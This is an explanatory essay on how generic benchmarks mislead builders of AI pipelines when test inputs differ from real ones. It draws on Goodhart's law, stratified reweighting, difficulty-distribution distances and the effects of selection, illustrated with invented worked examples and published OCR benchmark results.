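# When AI pipelines are judged on benchmarks that do not match their real inputs

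## Pipelines, benchmarks and Goodhart's law

An AI pipeline is a working system made up of several steps, and the people who run it judge it by its final output. An insurer's pipeline might use a document reader to turn a picture of a claim form into text, search the policy archive for the clause that applies, give the text and the clause to a language model, and check the model's answer before a clerk sees it. People usually choose each of these parts using a benchmark, a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, so that they can compare systems on the same material. Benchmarks are easy to consult, and many do their intended job well. But their inputs often differ from the ones a given pipeline will receive, and then a high score can mislead even when nobody has cheated or miscounted.

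Suppose the insurer picks the top document reader on a public benchmark of clean digital pages, and its customers then send in phone photographs of forms. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gives some idea of how much accuracy could suffer. It introduces PureDocBench, a benchmark of 1,475 generated pages, including invoices, medical records and logistics papers. Each page has a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a "real" capture, which is a phone photo of a printout or photocopy, a photo of a screen, or a screenshot after social-media compression. The wording and the answer key stay the same, so a change in score comes from the image. Across 58 systems, the average score was 11.61 points out of 100 lower on real captures than on clean pages. TeleOCR, a specialised document reader, led on clean pages with 87.16 but dropped to 69.08 on the captures. Google's Gemini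 3.6 Flash was sixth on clean pages with 79.97 and first on the captures with 75.73. An insurer that bought the clean-page winner would have passed over at least seven systems that scored higher on the captures.

The order might well differ again for phone photographs of forms alone, since the real captures mix several kinds of image. *TeleOCR* (2026), written by the reader's own developers, reports that TeleOCR beat existing end-to-end readers on the photographed pages of another benchmark, Wild-OmniDocBench. Results for a different reader, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, diverge much further. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, printed all 1,355 pages of the public benchmark OmniDocBench and scanned or photographed them under five conditions. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 came first with 93.19, but it scored 54.24 on PureDocBench's real captures. *Real5-OmniDocBench* comes mostly from the Baidu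 team that makes PaddleOCR-VL, which is a reason for some caution. But the camera cannot be the main explanation for the gap, because the same model scored only 64.46 on PureDocBench's clean pages. The pages themselves must differ in some way that affects its performance, so "photographed documents" is too coarse a description of what a document reader will face.

The insurer's real inputs are whatever its customers send, say 70% phone photographs, 20% scans and 10% digital files. These kinds and their shares form an input distribution. A stratum is one kind that the insurer scores separately, such as the scans. The benchmark has its own input distribution, here only clean digital pages, and the mismatch is the difference between the two distributions. A benchmark is generic if its makers built it for general comparison and did not sample the inputs of the pipeline under test. Its score is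 then a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters, which for the insurer is accuracy on its own mail.

### From monetary targets to prompts

The best-known warning about proxies comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in his encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and general turmoil of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but the breakdowns looked most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975 Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts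 pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his paper as the first to refer to the law. Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came two decades later. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern drew on a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin and wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier than Goodhart's but also more absolute. He described a relationship between two quantities that tends to weaken when people rely on it, which fits pipelines better. For pipelines, the relationship is that systems with higher benchmark scores also tend to do better on real inputs. It may be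 strong or weak, and it can survive a good deal of use.

Optimisation pressure is any choosing, tuning or training guided by the proxy, which here is the benchmark score. In a pipeline, it comes from ordinary engineering. A builder compares a dozen models and takes the one with the highest score. She rewrites the prompt, reruns the benchmark and keeps the new wording if the score went up. She adjusts the retrieval settings, such as the length of the stored passages and the number the search step passes to the model. She may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples that resemble the benchmark's.

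Picking one of five products applies very little optimisation pressure, while software that tries variants by itself can apply a great deal. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) studied such software improving the harness of AI agents, which is the code around a model that feeds it inputs, manages its context and runs its actions. According to the paper, an optimiser with a large search budget and a fixed test set can find versions that raise the score but do nothing for other tasks, or harm them. One optimiser, GEPA, showed this pattern. Its strong gains on a first set of tasks carried over weakly or negatively once a second set was added.

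### Four ways for a score and a goal to part

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In the paper's model, a "regulator" can observe only a metric M, not the goal G, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold. For a pipeline builder, G is performance on real inputs and M is the benchmark score, and the paper's four variants of the effect all have everyday counterparts.

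The regressional variant arises from noise alone. If M equals G plus a random error, selecting for high M also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a builder tries twenty prompts on a benchmark of 200 questions, and each prompt would answer 80% of such questions correctly in the long run. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so if the scores varied independently, the best would land near 85%. They are not fully independent, since all the prompts are tested on the same questions, so the true inflation is smaller. The winner's score still overstates its quality, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard this much as unavoidable with any inexact metric. Goodhart's central banks may have had a little of the same problem, because each picked the measure with the best record so far, and such a record is usually partly due to luck.

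Extremal effects appear when selection pushes the pipeline into a range where nobody has checked how the metric relates to answer quality. A builder might judge the search step by its hit rate, which is how often the passages it returns include the one with the answer. When the step returns three to ten passages, a higher hit rate goes with better answers, so she raises the number to two hundred. The hit rate approaches 100%, but the answers may get worse because the model has to find one relevant passage among many irrelevant ones.

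In the causal variant, the builder changes something that used to accompany quality, and her change breaks the link. For example, she notices that the readers with the best scores also produce tidy tables in the benchmark's preferred format. Careful extraction caused both the tidiness and the high scores. If she adds a final step that reformats every table, the score rises wherever the scoring rule penalised layout, but the figures in the cells are no more accurate.

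The problems above can affect a builder working alone, but the adversarial variant involves another party with different aims. A vendor who knows that customers buy from the top of a leaderboard can tune a product to its test items, so customers who choose by score are partly selecting for vendors who did this. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish an agent who exploits a metric already in use from one whose behaviour changes because the regulator attached a reward to the metric. The second case is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

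The variants of Goodhart's law often occur together, and a drop in performance after launch seldom shows which one caused it. Optimising harder for a proxy does not always do harm. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), whether it makes things worse or merely stops helping depends on how heavy-tailed the gap between proxy and goal is, meaning how often very large gaps occur.

The insurer did almost none of this. It made one choice from a public list. The score on clean pages had never measured accuracy on photographs, so the problem existed before anyone optimised anything. Mismatch is therefore different from a Goodhart effect, though each can worsen the other. If the insurer's engineers now spend a month improving the clean-page score, they will keep every change that raises it, including changes that don't improve accuracy on photographs or even reduce it.

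### Chance fit, contamination and mismatch

A benchmark score can mislead for three separate reasons, which call for different repairs. Even inferring from a score how a model would do on new items of the benchmark's own kind depends on certain conditions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three that are jointly sufficient: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent samples from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Weaker conditions may do for some purposes.

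Chance fit happens when the test set is too small for the number of decisions based on it, as with the twenty prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another example, adaptive overfitting, in which developers test and adjust against the same benchmark so often that it shapes their decisions, even though no test item enters the training data. Adding test items helps, as does checking the score less often.

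Contamination occurs when test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out, in which case the score partly measures memory. Adding items from the same published source does not help if those are in the training data too. The remedy is to write new items or keep test items private.

Mismatch remains after both repairs. The simplest way to see why is to split the error of a benchmark score into two parts:

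benchmark score − real performance = (benchmark score − score on endless fresh items of the benchmark's kind) + (score on endless fresh items of the benchmark's kind − real performance)

Chance fit and contamination are both in the first bracket. The chance part shrinks as the benchmark grows. If a system gets 90% of right-or-wrong items correct in the long run, its score has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points on a test of 1,355 items and about 0.03 points on a test of a million. The second bracket does not depend on the number of items, because it compares two input distributions and more items drawn from one give no information about the other.

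Measurements by Cui and colleagues illustrate this. On scanned pages, DeepSeek-OCR 2 scored 89.59 and Gemini-3 Pro 89.47, which is a tie for any practical purpose. On pages photographed at an angle, they scored 61.28 and 89.45. A benchmark of a million new scans, none of them in any training set, would measure the tie precisely but miss the difference on photographs. A firm whose customers photograph pages at an angle could lose 28 points by treating the two models as interchangeable. Similarly, TeleOCR ranked first on PureDocBench's clean pages even though they were generated from scratch, partly to reduce overlap with training data.

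*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) treats contamination as an extreme case of the general problem that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution. This is defensible in theory, but in practice it blurs the distinction builders need between a contaminated test set and one that doesn't match their pipeline's real inputs. A test set can be clean, secret and enormous and still not match those inputs.

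Freiesleben and Zezulka use the term "extrapolation" for drawing conclusions from a score about data or tasks outside its own distribution. They give additional conditions for this, chiefly that performance stays stable across the other data and tasks in question. Those conditions can be met. A firm choosing between systems may need only that the better system stays better, even if the scores change. Ranking transfer is the extent to which systems keep their order on other data. In image classification, Freiesleben and Zezulka find that rankings transfer much more reliably than absolute scores.

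### A museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) is an early and influential statement of the objection that a benchmark cannot represent more than it contains. The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything. Its rooms reflect someone's odd choice of categories, such as carrots and tall things. At the end, Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

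"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" criticises the habit of treating a few famous benchmarks as measures of general ability, so that a record score counts as progress towards flexible, general AI. The paper defines a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric, which a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods on some task. Such a dataset is always finite, and particular people assembled it from particular sources for a purpose. There is no list of all the situations that general ability covers, so no dataset can be a fair sample of them. A score on the dataset therefore lacks construct validity as a measure of general ability, which is the psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is named after. A bigger dataset does not solve the problem, because someone still has to choose what goes into it.

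*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* is a position paper that makes a conceptual argument. It does not estimate how far any score is off, nor does it deny that benchmarks are useful for comparing methods on a stated task. The concern was still current in 2025, when *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences to see how the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with construct validity. The review ended with a call for better practice and a checklist.

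For someone running a pipeline, the argument is less discouraging than it sounds, because it applies most strongly when the thing to be measured has no boundary. The insurer only needs to measure how well a reader handles the mail that arrives at one address, not general document understanding. That mail is a finite stream in which each kind of item has a frequency, so the firm can label a representative sample and use it as a test set to estimate performance on the whole stream. The sample will become outdated as the mail changes, and labelling it costs money, which is much of the reason firms use public scores instead.

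## How a different mix of inputs changes scores and rankings

A benchmark score is an average, so when the inputs differ in kind, the score depends on how many there are of each. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides evaluation into selecting the test items, scoring the answers, and combining the item scores into a total. A mismatch between the benchmark and a pipeline's real inputs arises when the test items are selected.

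If every input belongs to exactly one stratum, then

overall score = sum over strata of (share of the stratum × accuracy on it)

The accuracy on each type of input is a property of the pipeline, but each type's share of the inputs can differ between the test set and the work the pipeline will face.

### Two pipelines that swap places

Suppose an accounting firm is choosing between two pipelines, A and B, to read its suppliers' paperwork. The firm sorts the pages into clean text, scans and tables. All figures in this example are invented.

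| Stratum | Share of benchmark | Share of real inputs | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 80% | 30% | 95% | 88% |
| Scans | 10% | 50% | 60% | 78% |
| Tables | 10% | 20% | 60% | 70% |

With the benchmark's shares, the formula gives

A: (0.80 × 95) + (0.10 × 60) + (0.10 × 60) = 76.0 + 6.0 + 6.0 = 88.0

B: (0.80 × 88) + (0.10 × 78) + (0.10 × 70) = 70.4 + 7.8 + 7.0 = 85.2

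With the firm's own shares, it gives

A: (0.30 × 95) + (0.50 × 60) + (0.20 × 60) = 28.5 + 30.0 + 12.0 = 70.5

B: (0.30 × 88) + (0.50 × 78) + (0.20 × 70) = 26.4 + 39.0 + 14.0 = 79.4

A scores 2.8 points higher than the alternative on the benchmark but 8.9 points lower on the firm's own pages. At 10,000 pages a month, a firm that chose A for its benchmark score would get about 890 more pages wrong each month than with the alternative.

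The ranking reverses because A leads by 7 points on clean text but trails by 18 on scans and 10 on tables. If scans and tables are equally common, the pipelines tie when two-thirds of the pages are clean text, and B wins when the share is lower. A rough estimate of the firm's mix can therefore be enough to choose between them. If a clerk opens a few boxes of mail and finds that well under half the pages are clean text, the firm knows enough to prefer B.

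If B had also been better on clean text, it would have scored higher than A on any mix. A pipeline that leads in every stratum leads overall, provided both are tested on the same mix. When two vendors each report a score on their own test set, the mixes may differ, so the pipeline that is better in every stratum can still have the lower score.

Pairs like A and B do occur. In *Benchmark Transparency*, Kovatchev and Lease (2024) compared two of the best models on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Both scored 90 on F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap the reference answer. One seemed to do better on the easy questions and the other on the hard ones, though Kovatchev and Lease call this anecdotal.

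*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) multiplies the gap between two models on the original benchmark by their gap on a version with different items, and counts a strict rank reversal if the product is negative. For A and B, the product is 2.8 × −8.9, so their ranking reverses. The paper also counts reversals among random selections of items, matched for length and composition, and reports only the excess. This is sensible because two nearly equal models can swap places on any fresh draw of items, even when the mix stays the same.

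### The ways in which inputs differ

The accounting firm's problem came only from the shares of each kind of input. Benchmark makers have to choose some mix, and they may have good reasons to choose one that no user will ever meet. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), which tests models on generating web pages, sets its languages at 30% Chinese, 30% English and 40% spread evenly over six others. This balance is meant to separate a model's ability to work across languages from its exposure to the most common ones, and it makes sense for that purpose. But for a web agency in Hamburg whose clients nearly all write in German, only 53 of the 796 items, under 7%, are in the right language.

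The mix of real inputs also varies among users of the same service. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared groups of English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models. It used a measure called MAUVE, on which a value near 0 means little overlap. The average was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, and 0.05 between prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo. A benchmark that closely matches use in one place could therefore be a poor match elsewhere.

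Seegmiller and Preum also report a "73% average loss" in performance. They fine-tuned small models on prompts from one setting and tested them in another, against models fine-tuned on prompts from the test setting. The latter won 73% of the head-to-head comparisons. This result is evidence about the choice of training data, not an estimate of how far a benchmark score would fall.

Wording and length can change the accuracy within a stratum. The benchmark and the firm may both use scanned invoices, but the firm's run to nine pages and use abbreviations that only its suppliers understand. Kovatchev and Lease measured the effect of such properties on SQuAD, with 125 models, and on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with ten. For each of six properties, they sorted the items from low to high and divided them into ten test sets. For length, one set held the shortest tenth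 of the items and another the longest. A model's scores across the ten length sets had a standard deviation of 1.8 points on both benchmarks, only slightly more than the 1.2 and 1.0 points, respectively, for random samples of the same size. For perplexity, which is how unexpected the wording is to a language model, the standard deviations were 2.9 and 1.5 points. These effects are small, but SQuAD's passages are single paragraphs, so the result on length does not extend to a ninety-page contract.

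Difficulty mattered far more. It shifted scores by 12.5 points on SQuAD and 21.0 on MNLI, and it changed the ranking of models by more than chance in seven of the ten test sets on each. For the other properties, rankings were generally more stable than scores. The design exaggerates the effect most users will see, since few of them receive only the hardest tenth of inputs. Still, the results suggest that someone with time to check only one property of a benchmark should check whether its items are about as hard as the real inputs.

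The context surrounding a question may affect accuracy even when the topic is the same, but it is harder to measure. A benchmark question usually comes with only what the model needs to answer it. In a working pipeline, the same question may come at the end of an email thread, next to four retrieved passages, three of them irrelevant. Real inputs can also have too little context. Someone filing a public bug report has to explain the problem to strangers, while a developer asking a coding agent for help may leave out most of the explanation.

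The real task may also have a different standard for a correct answer. For example, a benchmark may accept "March 2026" as an invoice date, but that answer is wrong for a firm whose ledger needs the day. When people judge the answers, the standard depends on who they are. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) simulated this with DICES, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot conversations, by shifting the mix of raters towards the makeup of the US population. In that dataset, changing the content of the conversations moved the data further from the target than changing the raters did. The relative size of these effects could easily be different for questions of taste or offence in another country.

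How finely a firm divides its inputs partly determines whether a difference counts as one in shares or in accuracies. If the firm splits "scans" into straight and crooked ones, a batch of unusually crooked scans becomes a difference in shares. The firm can treat differences in difficulty, length and context the same way if it has enough labelled items in each of the smaller groups. This doesn't work for a different standard of correctness, which changes the score while the input stays the same, so the firm can only correct for it by grading the answers again.

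*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a change in average performance along these lines. In terms of strata, the split is

real score − benchmark score = sum of ((real share − benchmark share) × benchmark accuracy) + sum of (real share × (real accuracy − benchmark accuracy))

Suppose the accounting firm's scans come from an ageing office copier, and A reads only 50% of them correctly instead of the benchmark's 60%. The change in shares lowers A's score by 17.5 points, as before. The copier lowers it by another 0.50 × 10 = 5 points, to a real score of 65.5. The 50% is itself an average, and A may do much worse on some groups of scans, such as forms from one supplier that it misreads almost every time. The paper's method searches for such subgroups after an expert has set the smallest group and the smallest drop worth finding.

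### Reweighting a benchmark to the real mix

The calculation that put B ahead reweighted the benchmark accuracies by the firm's own shares, so it needed no new test. The firm needs a rough count of its inputs and the benchmark results broken down by stratum. Several public benchmarks label their items by subject, grade or difficulty, but few are likely to have labels that match the way a firm would sort its own mail.

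If the firm has results for individual items, it can do the same by weighting each item by its stratum's real share divided by its benchmark share. Clean pages get a weight of 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, scans get 5 and tables get 2. On a benchmark of 1,000 pages, A answers 760 clean pages, 60 scans and 60 tables correctly. The weighted count is 285 + 300 + 120 = 705 out of 1,000, or 70.5% again.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, generalize this weighted average into what they call a deployment-weighted score. They also show how to estimate it more precisely when correct labels are scarce, by adding easily obtained evidence such as another model's grades. In experiments on eight public benchmarks, they estimated how accuracy varied with properties such as difficulty or question length. Adding this evidence cut the squared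 error by a factor of about 5.5 compared with using the same labels alone. They derive the deployment-weighted version mathematically but do not test it. The derivation assumes that every kind of input found in use also occurs in the benchmark and that accuracy on each kind is the same in both places, and reweighting fails if either assumption is false.

Reweighting cannot correct for a stratum that is missing from the benchmark. Suppose 15% of the firm's pages are handwritten, the rest keep their old proportions, and the benchmark has no handwriting. The weight for handwritten pages would be 0.15 divided by zero, which is undefined. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) makes the general point that performance can be compared only on inputs common to both datasets, and that new kinds of input may require new data and labels.

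The firm can still calculate a range for each overall score. Depending on how well each handles handwriting, B would score between 67.5 and 82.5 and A between 59.9 and 74.9. The ranges overlap, but the other pages give B a 7.6-point lead overall, so A would have to beat it on handwriting by more than 50 points to win. That seems unlikely enough for the firm to choose B, but a 15-point range is far too wide for deciding how many clerks to keep for checking.

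A stratum that is present but rare in the benchmark causes a milder form of the same problem. In the benchmark of 1,000 pages, 100 scans carry half the weight of the new score, so the standard error of A's score rises from about 0.9 points to 2.6. With more extreme shares, a few unusual items could decide the result. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) limits this by keeping the reweighted data close to the original while matching selected statistics of the target data.

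The copier breaks the other assumption. Reweighting gives A 70.5, but its real score is 65.5. The firm can't find this difference from benchmark results alone, so it has to label some of its own pages to learn how well A reads its scans. In a real case, the difference was much larger: PaddleOCR-VL-1.6's scores on two collections of captured pages were nearly 39 points apart.

In this example, the two pipelines' ranking changes less easily than their scores. If B also lost ten points on the copier's scans, its score would fall to 74.4, still well ahead of A's. B would have to lose nearly 28 points on those scans for A to catch up.

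Two other approaches try to avoid the need for an exact match between strata. Kovatchev and Lease used the measured differences between datasets in difficulty, length and the other properties to predict a model's score on a new topic. Their average error was 4.1 points on SQuAD and 0.9 on MNLI, compared with 5.9 and 2.1 points for assuming that the score would stay the same. Even so, the remaining error on SQuAD is larger than the gap between A and B on the benchmark.

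Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, adjust the weights of benchmark items until the resulting ranking agrees with data on which of two models does better at a downstream task. In experiments with 4,576 models and six benchmarks, the new weights could also rank models that had not been used to set them. The basic version of the method needs many models and many questions, although an idealised experiment suggests that 20 well-chosen models might be enough. A platform that hosts hundreds of models could try this, but an accounting firm choosing between two models would not have the data to fit the weights.

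### Difficulty as a single scale

Strata work well when inputs fall into obvious kinds, but difficulty has no natural boundaries. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a continuous scale from 0 for the easiest item to 1 for the hardest. A benchmark is then a distribution over that scale, with each item weighted equally. The user's target is another distribution, which may represent the difficulties expected in use. Two models' performance can be compared at each level of difficulty. The benchmark gap is the average difference over the benchmark's distribution, and the target gap is the average difference over the target distribution.

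Sun and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand along a ruler, with the same amount of sand in both heaps, this is the smallest average distance the grains must move to turn one heap into the other. A distance of 0.10 means the grains move a tenth of the ruler's length on average. Moving an item from "hard" to "slightly harder" therefore adds much less to the distance than moving it from one end of the scale to the other.

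The theorem is

|benchmark gap − target gap| ≤ L × distance

where L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes along the difficulty scale. The proof follows the sand. Each grain moves from some difficulty in the benchmark to some difficulty in the target, and on the way the gap between the models can change by at most L times the distance it travels. Averaged over all the grains, the change is at most L times the average journey, and the cheapest way of moving the sand gives the tightest bound.

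If the gap between two models' scores is larger than L × distance on either the target or the benchmark, the models must rank in the same order on both. A builder can see only the benchmark gap, so the useful check is whether a model's benchmark lead is larger than L × distance.

Suppose one model leads by 7 points on the easiest items and trails by 18 on the hardest, and the gap changes steadily in between. The total change is 25 points, so L is 0.25. If the benchmark is 0.164 away from the target, the gap on the benchmark and the gap on the target differ by at most 4.1 points. A benchmark lead of 5 points therefore can't reverse on the target, but a lead of 2.8 might, since the theorem gives only a worst case.

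In practice nobody observes the gap exactly, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Sun and colleagues add a term for this, about 4.3 points at 95% confidence for 500 items with eight attempts each. More attempts shrink that term but don't change the distance. L is a bigger practical obstacle, because a builder must estimate it from results at many levels of difficulty, and could often reweight those results directly instead.

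Sun and colleagues then measured 25 popular benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, coding and medicine. They estimated each item's difficulty mostly from the successes and failures of 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. For agent tasks, they used published results from a larger group of models. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 from the reference distribution. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, was furthest at 0.178. MATH-500 was at 0.164 and the medical benchmark MedQA at 0.157. CORE-Bench Hard was closest at 0.036.

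Sun and colleagues measured each benchmark's distance from a uniform distribution, which has equal numbers of items at every level of difficulty. They did not measure the difficulty of anyone's real inputs. They defend the uniform reference as a neutral default for someone who doesn't know where on the difficulty scale two models differ, and they prove that it is the only choice that preserves the average gap in the worst case. But if a tutoring service's questions had the same spread of difficulty as ScienceQA's, the distance between the two would be zero, whatever the published figure. Each benchmark's scale also runs from its own easiest item to its own hardest, so 0.5 on a school test and 0.5 on an olympiad are not equally hard. A firm that wanted to know how far a benchmark is from its own inputs would have to run the same models on a labelled sample of those inputs and place the sample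 on the benchmark's scale.

Eight of the 25 benchmarks also had no items in a stretch covering at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. As with the missing handwriting stratum, if a model improves only on items in that range, its benchmark score may not change, however often the test is repeated.

Matching the distribution can bring a benchmark's ranking of models closer to the rankings from similar tests. Sun and colleagues pruned each of eight mathematics benchmarks so that the remaining items were spread more evenly over the scale, then compared its ranking with the one from the other seven. The average rank correlation, on which 1 means identical order, rose from 0.890 to 0.930, compared with 0.895 after random pruning to the same size. More than half of the gain came from a single benchmark, Minerva-Math, which rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three of the eight didn't change. The study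 compared each benchmark only with other mathematics benchmarks, which may all miss problems that real use would expose.

Inputs can differ in ways other than difficulty, and the method Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulty leaves these out. Their statistical model gives each system one ability and each item one difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. This implies that the abler system has the better chance on every item, so no change of mix could reverse a ranking. On MedQA, however, the generally stronger of two models did worse than the weaker one in about 26% of item-by-item comparisons, some of them no doubt by chance. Sun and colleagues tried statistical models with two or three kinds of ability, but the fits were unstable. With only one ability per system, a scan and a table can have the same difficulty score even though one pipeline is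 much better at scans and another at tables. A firm that receives both should count them separately, even if their difficulty scores are similar.

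## How tuning and selection widen the gap

Suppose the accounting firm chooses pipeline B and asks an engineer to improve it. B scores 85.2 on the benchmark and 79.4 on the firm's own pages, so the benchmark score is 5.8 points too high. The engineer has no labelled sample of the firm's pages, so she can see only the benchmark score. Whether the gap grows depends on which changes she makes to raise that score. All figures for B are still invented.

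### Effort and trade-offs

Suppose an engineer could spend a week adding either 1 point to B's accuracy on clean text or 4 points to its accuracy on scans. The benchmark is 80% clean text and 10% scans, so working on clean text would raise the benchmark score by 0.8 points, and working on scans would raise it by 0.4. The firm's own pages are 30% clean text and 50% scans, so accuracy on them would rise by 0.3 points from the work on clean text and 2.0 points from the work on scans. An engineer who follows the benchmark score will choose clean text, even though that improves accuracy on the firm's pages by less than a sixth as much.

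After five weeks of this, B reads 93% of clean pages correctly. It scores 89.2 on the benchmark and 80.9 in use, so the gap has grown to 8.3 points. She has not made the pipeline worse, but five weeks on scans would have given 87.2 on the benchmark and 89.4 in use, which is 8.5 points higher in use than the firm has now.

The score can mislead her even when the numbers are less lopsided. Clean text is eight times as common as scans in the benchmark, so a week on scans raises the score more only if it adds over eight times as many points on scans as a week on clean text adds on clean text. On the firm's pages, it only has to add over 0.6 times as many. If the true ratio is between 0.6 and 8, she will choose the wrong job if she follows the benchmark score. This usually corrects itself after some wasted weeks, because the last few errors on clean text are hard to remove, and work on scans starts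 to raise even the benchmark score more.

Trade-offs can do actual damage. For example, the engineer might make B read the text stored inside a PDF file instead of the picture of the page. That helps with digital files, where the stored text is exact, but it hurts with scans if the office copier has stored its own error-filled text in them. Suppose the change adds 2 points on clean text and costs 3 on scans:

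benchmark: (0.80 × 2) − (0.10 × 3) = +1.3

real inputs: (0.30 × 2) − (0.50 × 3) = −0.9

She keeps the change because the score went up. If she finds six such changes, B reads all the clean text correctly but only 60% of the scans. It then scores 93.0 on the benchmark and 74.0 in use, and the firm would have been better off if she had done nothing. As with effort, any change that loses between 0.6 and 8 points on scans for each point it gains on clean text raises the benchmark score and lowers real performance.

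### Picking the best of many variants

Engineers also generate variants in bulk, by combining prompts, models and settings, and keep whichever scores highest. How much this helps depends on the correlation, across the variants, between benchmark score and real performance. The calculation is simple if the two are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and that they are related by a straight line with even scatter around it. Then

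expected true gain = correlation × expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution

The gain is how much better the winner performs on real inputs than the average variant, in standard deviations of real performance. The expected maximum is how far the winner's benchmark score lies above the average, in standard deviations of benchmark score. The correlation is the fraction of that lead that carries over to real performance.

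| Variants tried | Winner's lead on the benchmark | True gain at correlation 0.9 | At 0.6 | At 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.94 | 0.97 |

When the best of 100 variants is chosen by benchmark score, its expected true gain is about 2.3 standard deviations if the score has a correlation of 0.9 with true performance, but only 0.75 if the correlation is 0.3. Choosing from just three variants at 0.9 gives about the same expected gain as choosing from 100 at 0.3. Testing more variants does little to make up for a poor benchmark, since even 1,000 variants at 0.3 give a smaller expected gain than ten at 0.9.

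Suppose the variants' real accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the benchmark score is real accuracy plus an independent error. If the correlation between the two is 0.9, the top scorer of 100 variants appears 5.6 points better than average and is really 4.5 points better. At a correlation of 0.3, it appears 16.7 points better and is really 1.5 points better. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), which compares Goodhart's law with limits on measurement in physics, gives the general rule that the share of the benchmark gain that is real equals the square of the correlation, and the rest is error. This inflation is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable. As the engineer tries more variants, the real share stays the same, but the inflation in points keeps growing.

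The correlation depends on the mismatch and also on how the variants differ from one another. Suppose accuracy varies equally in all three strata, and a variant that is good at scans is no more likely than any other to be good at clean text or tables. Even with an endless test set, the correlation between benchmark score and real performance would be

(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2) / √((0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) × (0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²)) = 0.31 / 0.50 = 0.62

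If variants that do well in one stratum tend to do well in the others, with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair of strata, the result is 0.95. If variants that do better on clean text tend to do worse on scans, with a correlation of −0.5 between those two strata, the result drops to 0.26. When that correlation is below about −0.72, the result becomes negative, and picking the top-scoring variant lowers real performance on average. The same benchmark may therefore work well for choosing between models from different vendors, which differ mainly in overall quality, but poorly for choosing the settings of a single pipeline.

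### Choosing between finalists

Selection also weakens the correlation between benchmark score and real performance among the candidates that remain, an effect called range restriction. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 over all candidates, so the benchmark score accounts for 81% of the variance in real performance and the other 19% is scatter. The firm then draws up a shortlist whose benchmark scores have only a fifth of the original standard deviation. The variance that the score accounts for shrinks by a factor of 25, from 0.81 to about 0.032. The scatter is still 0.19, because two pipelines with the same benchmark score can differ in use as much as before. The score now accounts for 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.19), or about 15% of the variance, and the correlation is the square root of that, about 0.38.

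If the firm picked two of the original candidates at random, the one with the higher benchmark score would be better in use about 86% of the time. For two finalists, it would be about 62%, assuming their scores are still roughly normally distributed. So a high correlation in a study of fifty models of all sizes is weak evidence about the top five, which are usually the ones a buyer considers.

### When more selection stops helping

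Under the normal distribution, the true gain keeps growing as long as the correlation is positive, however hard the engineer selects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked whether this holds for other distributions. They write

measure = goal + discrepancy

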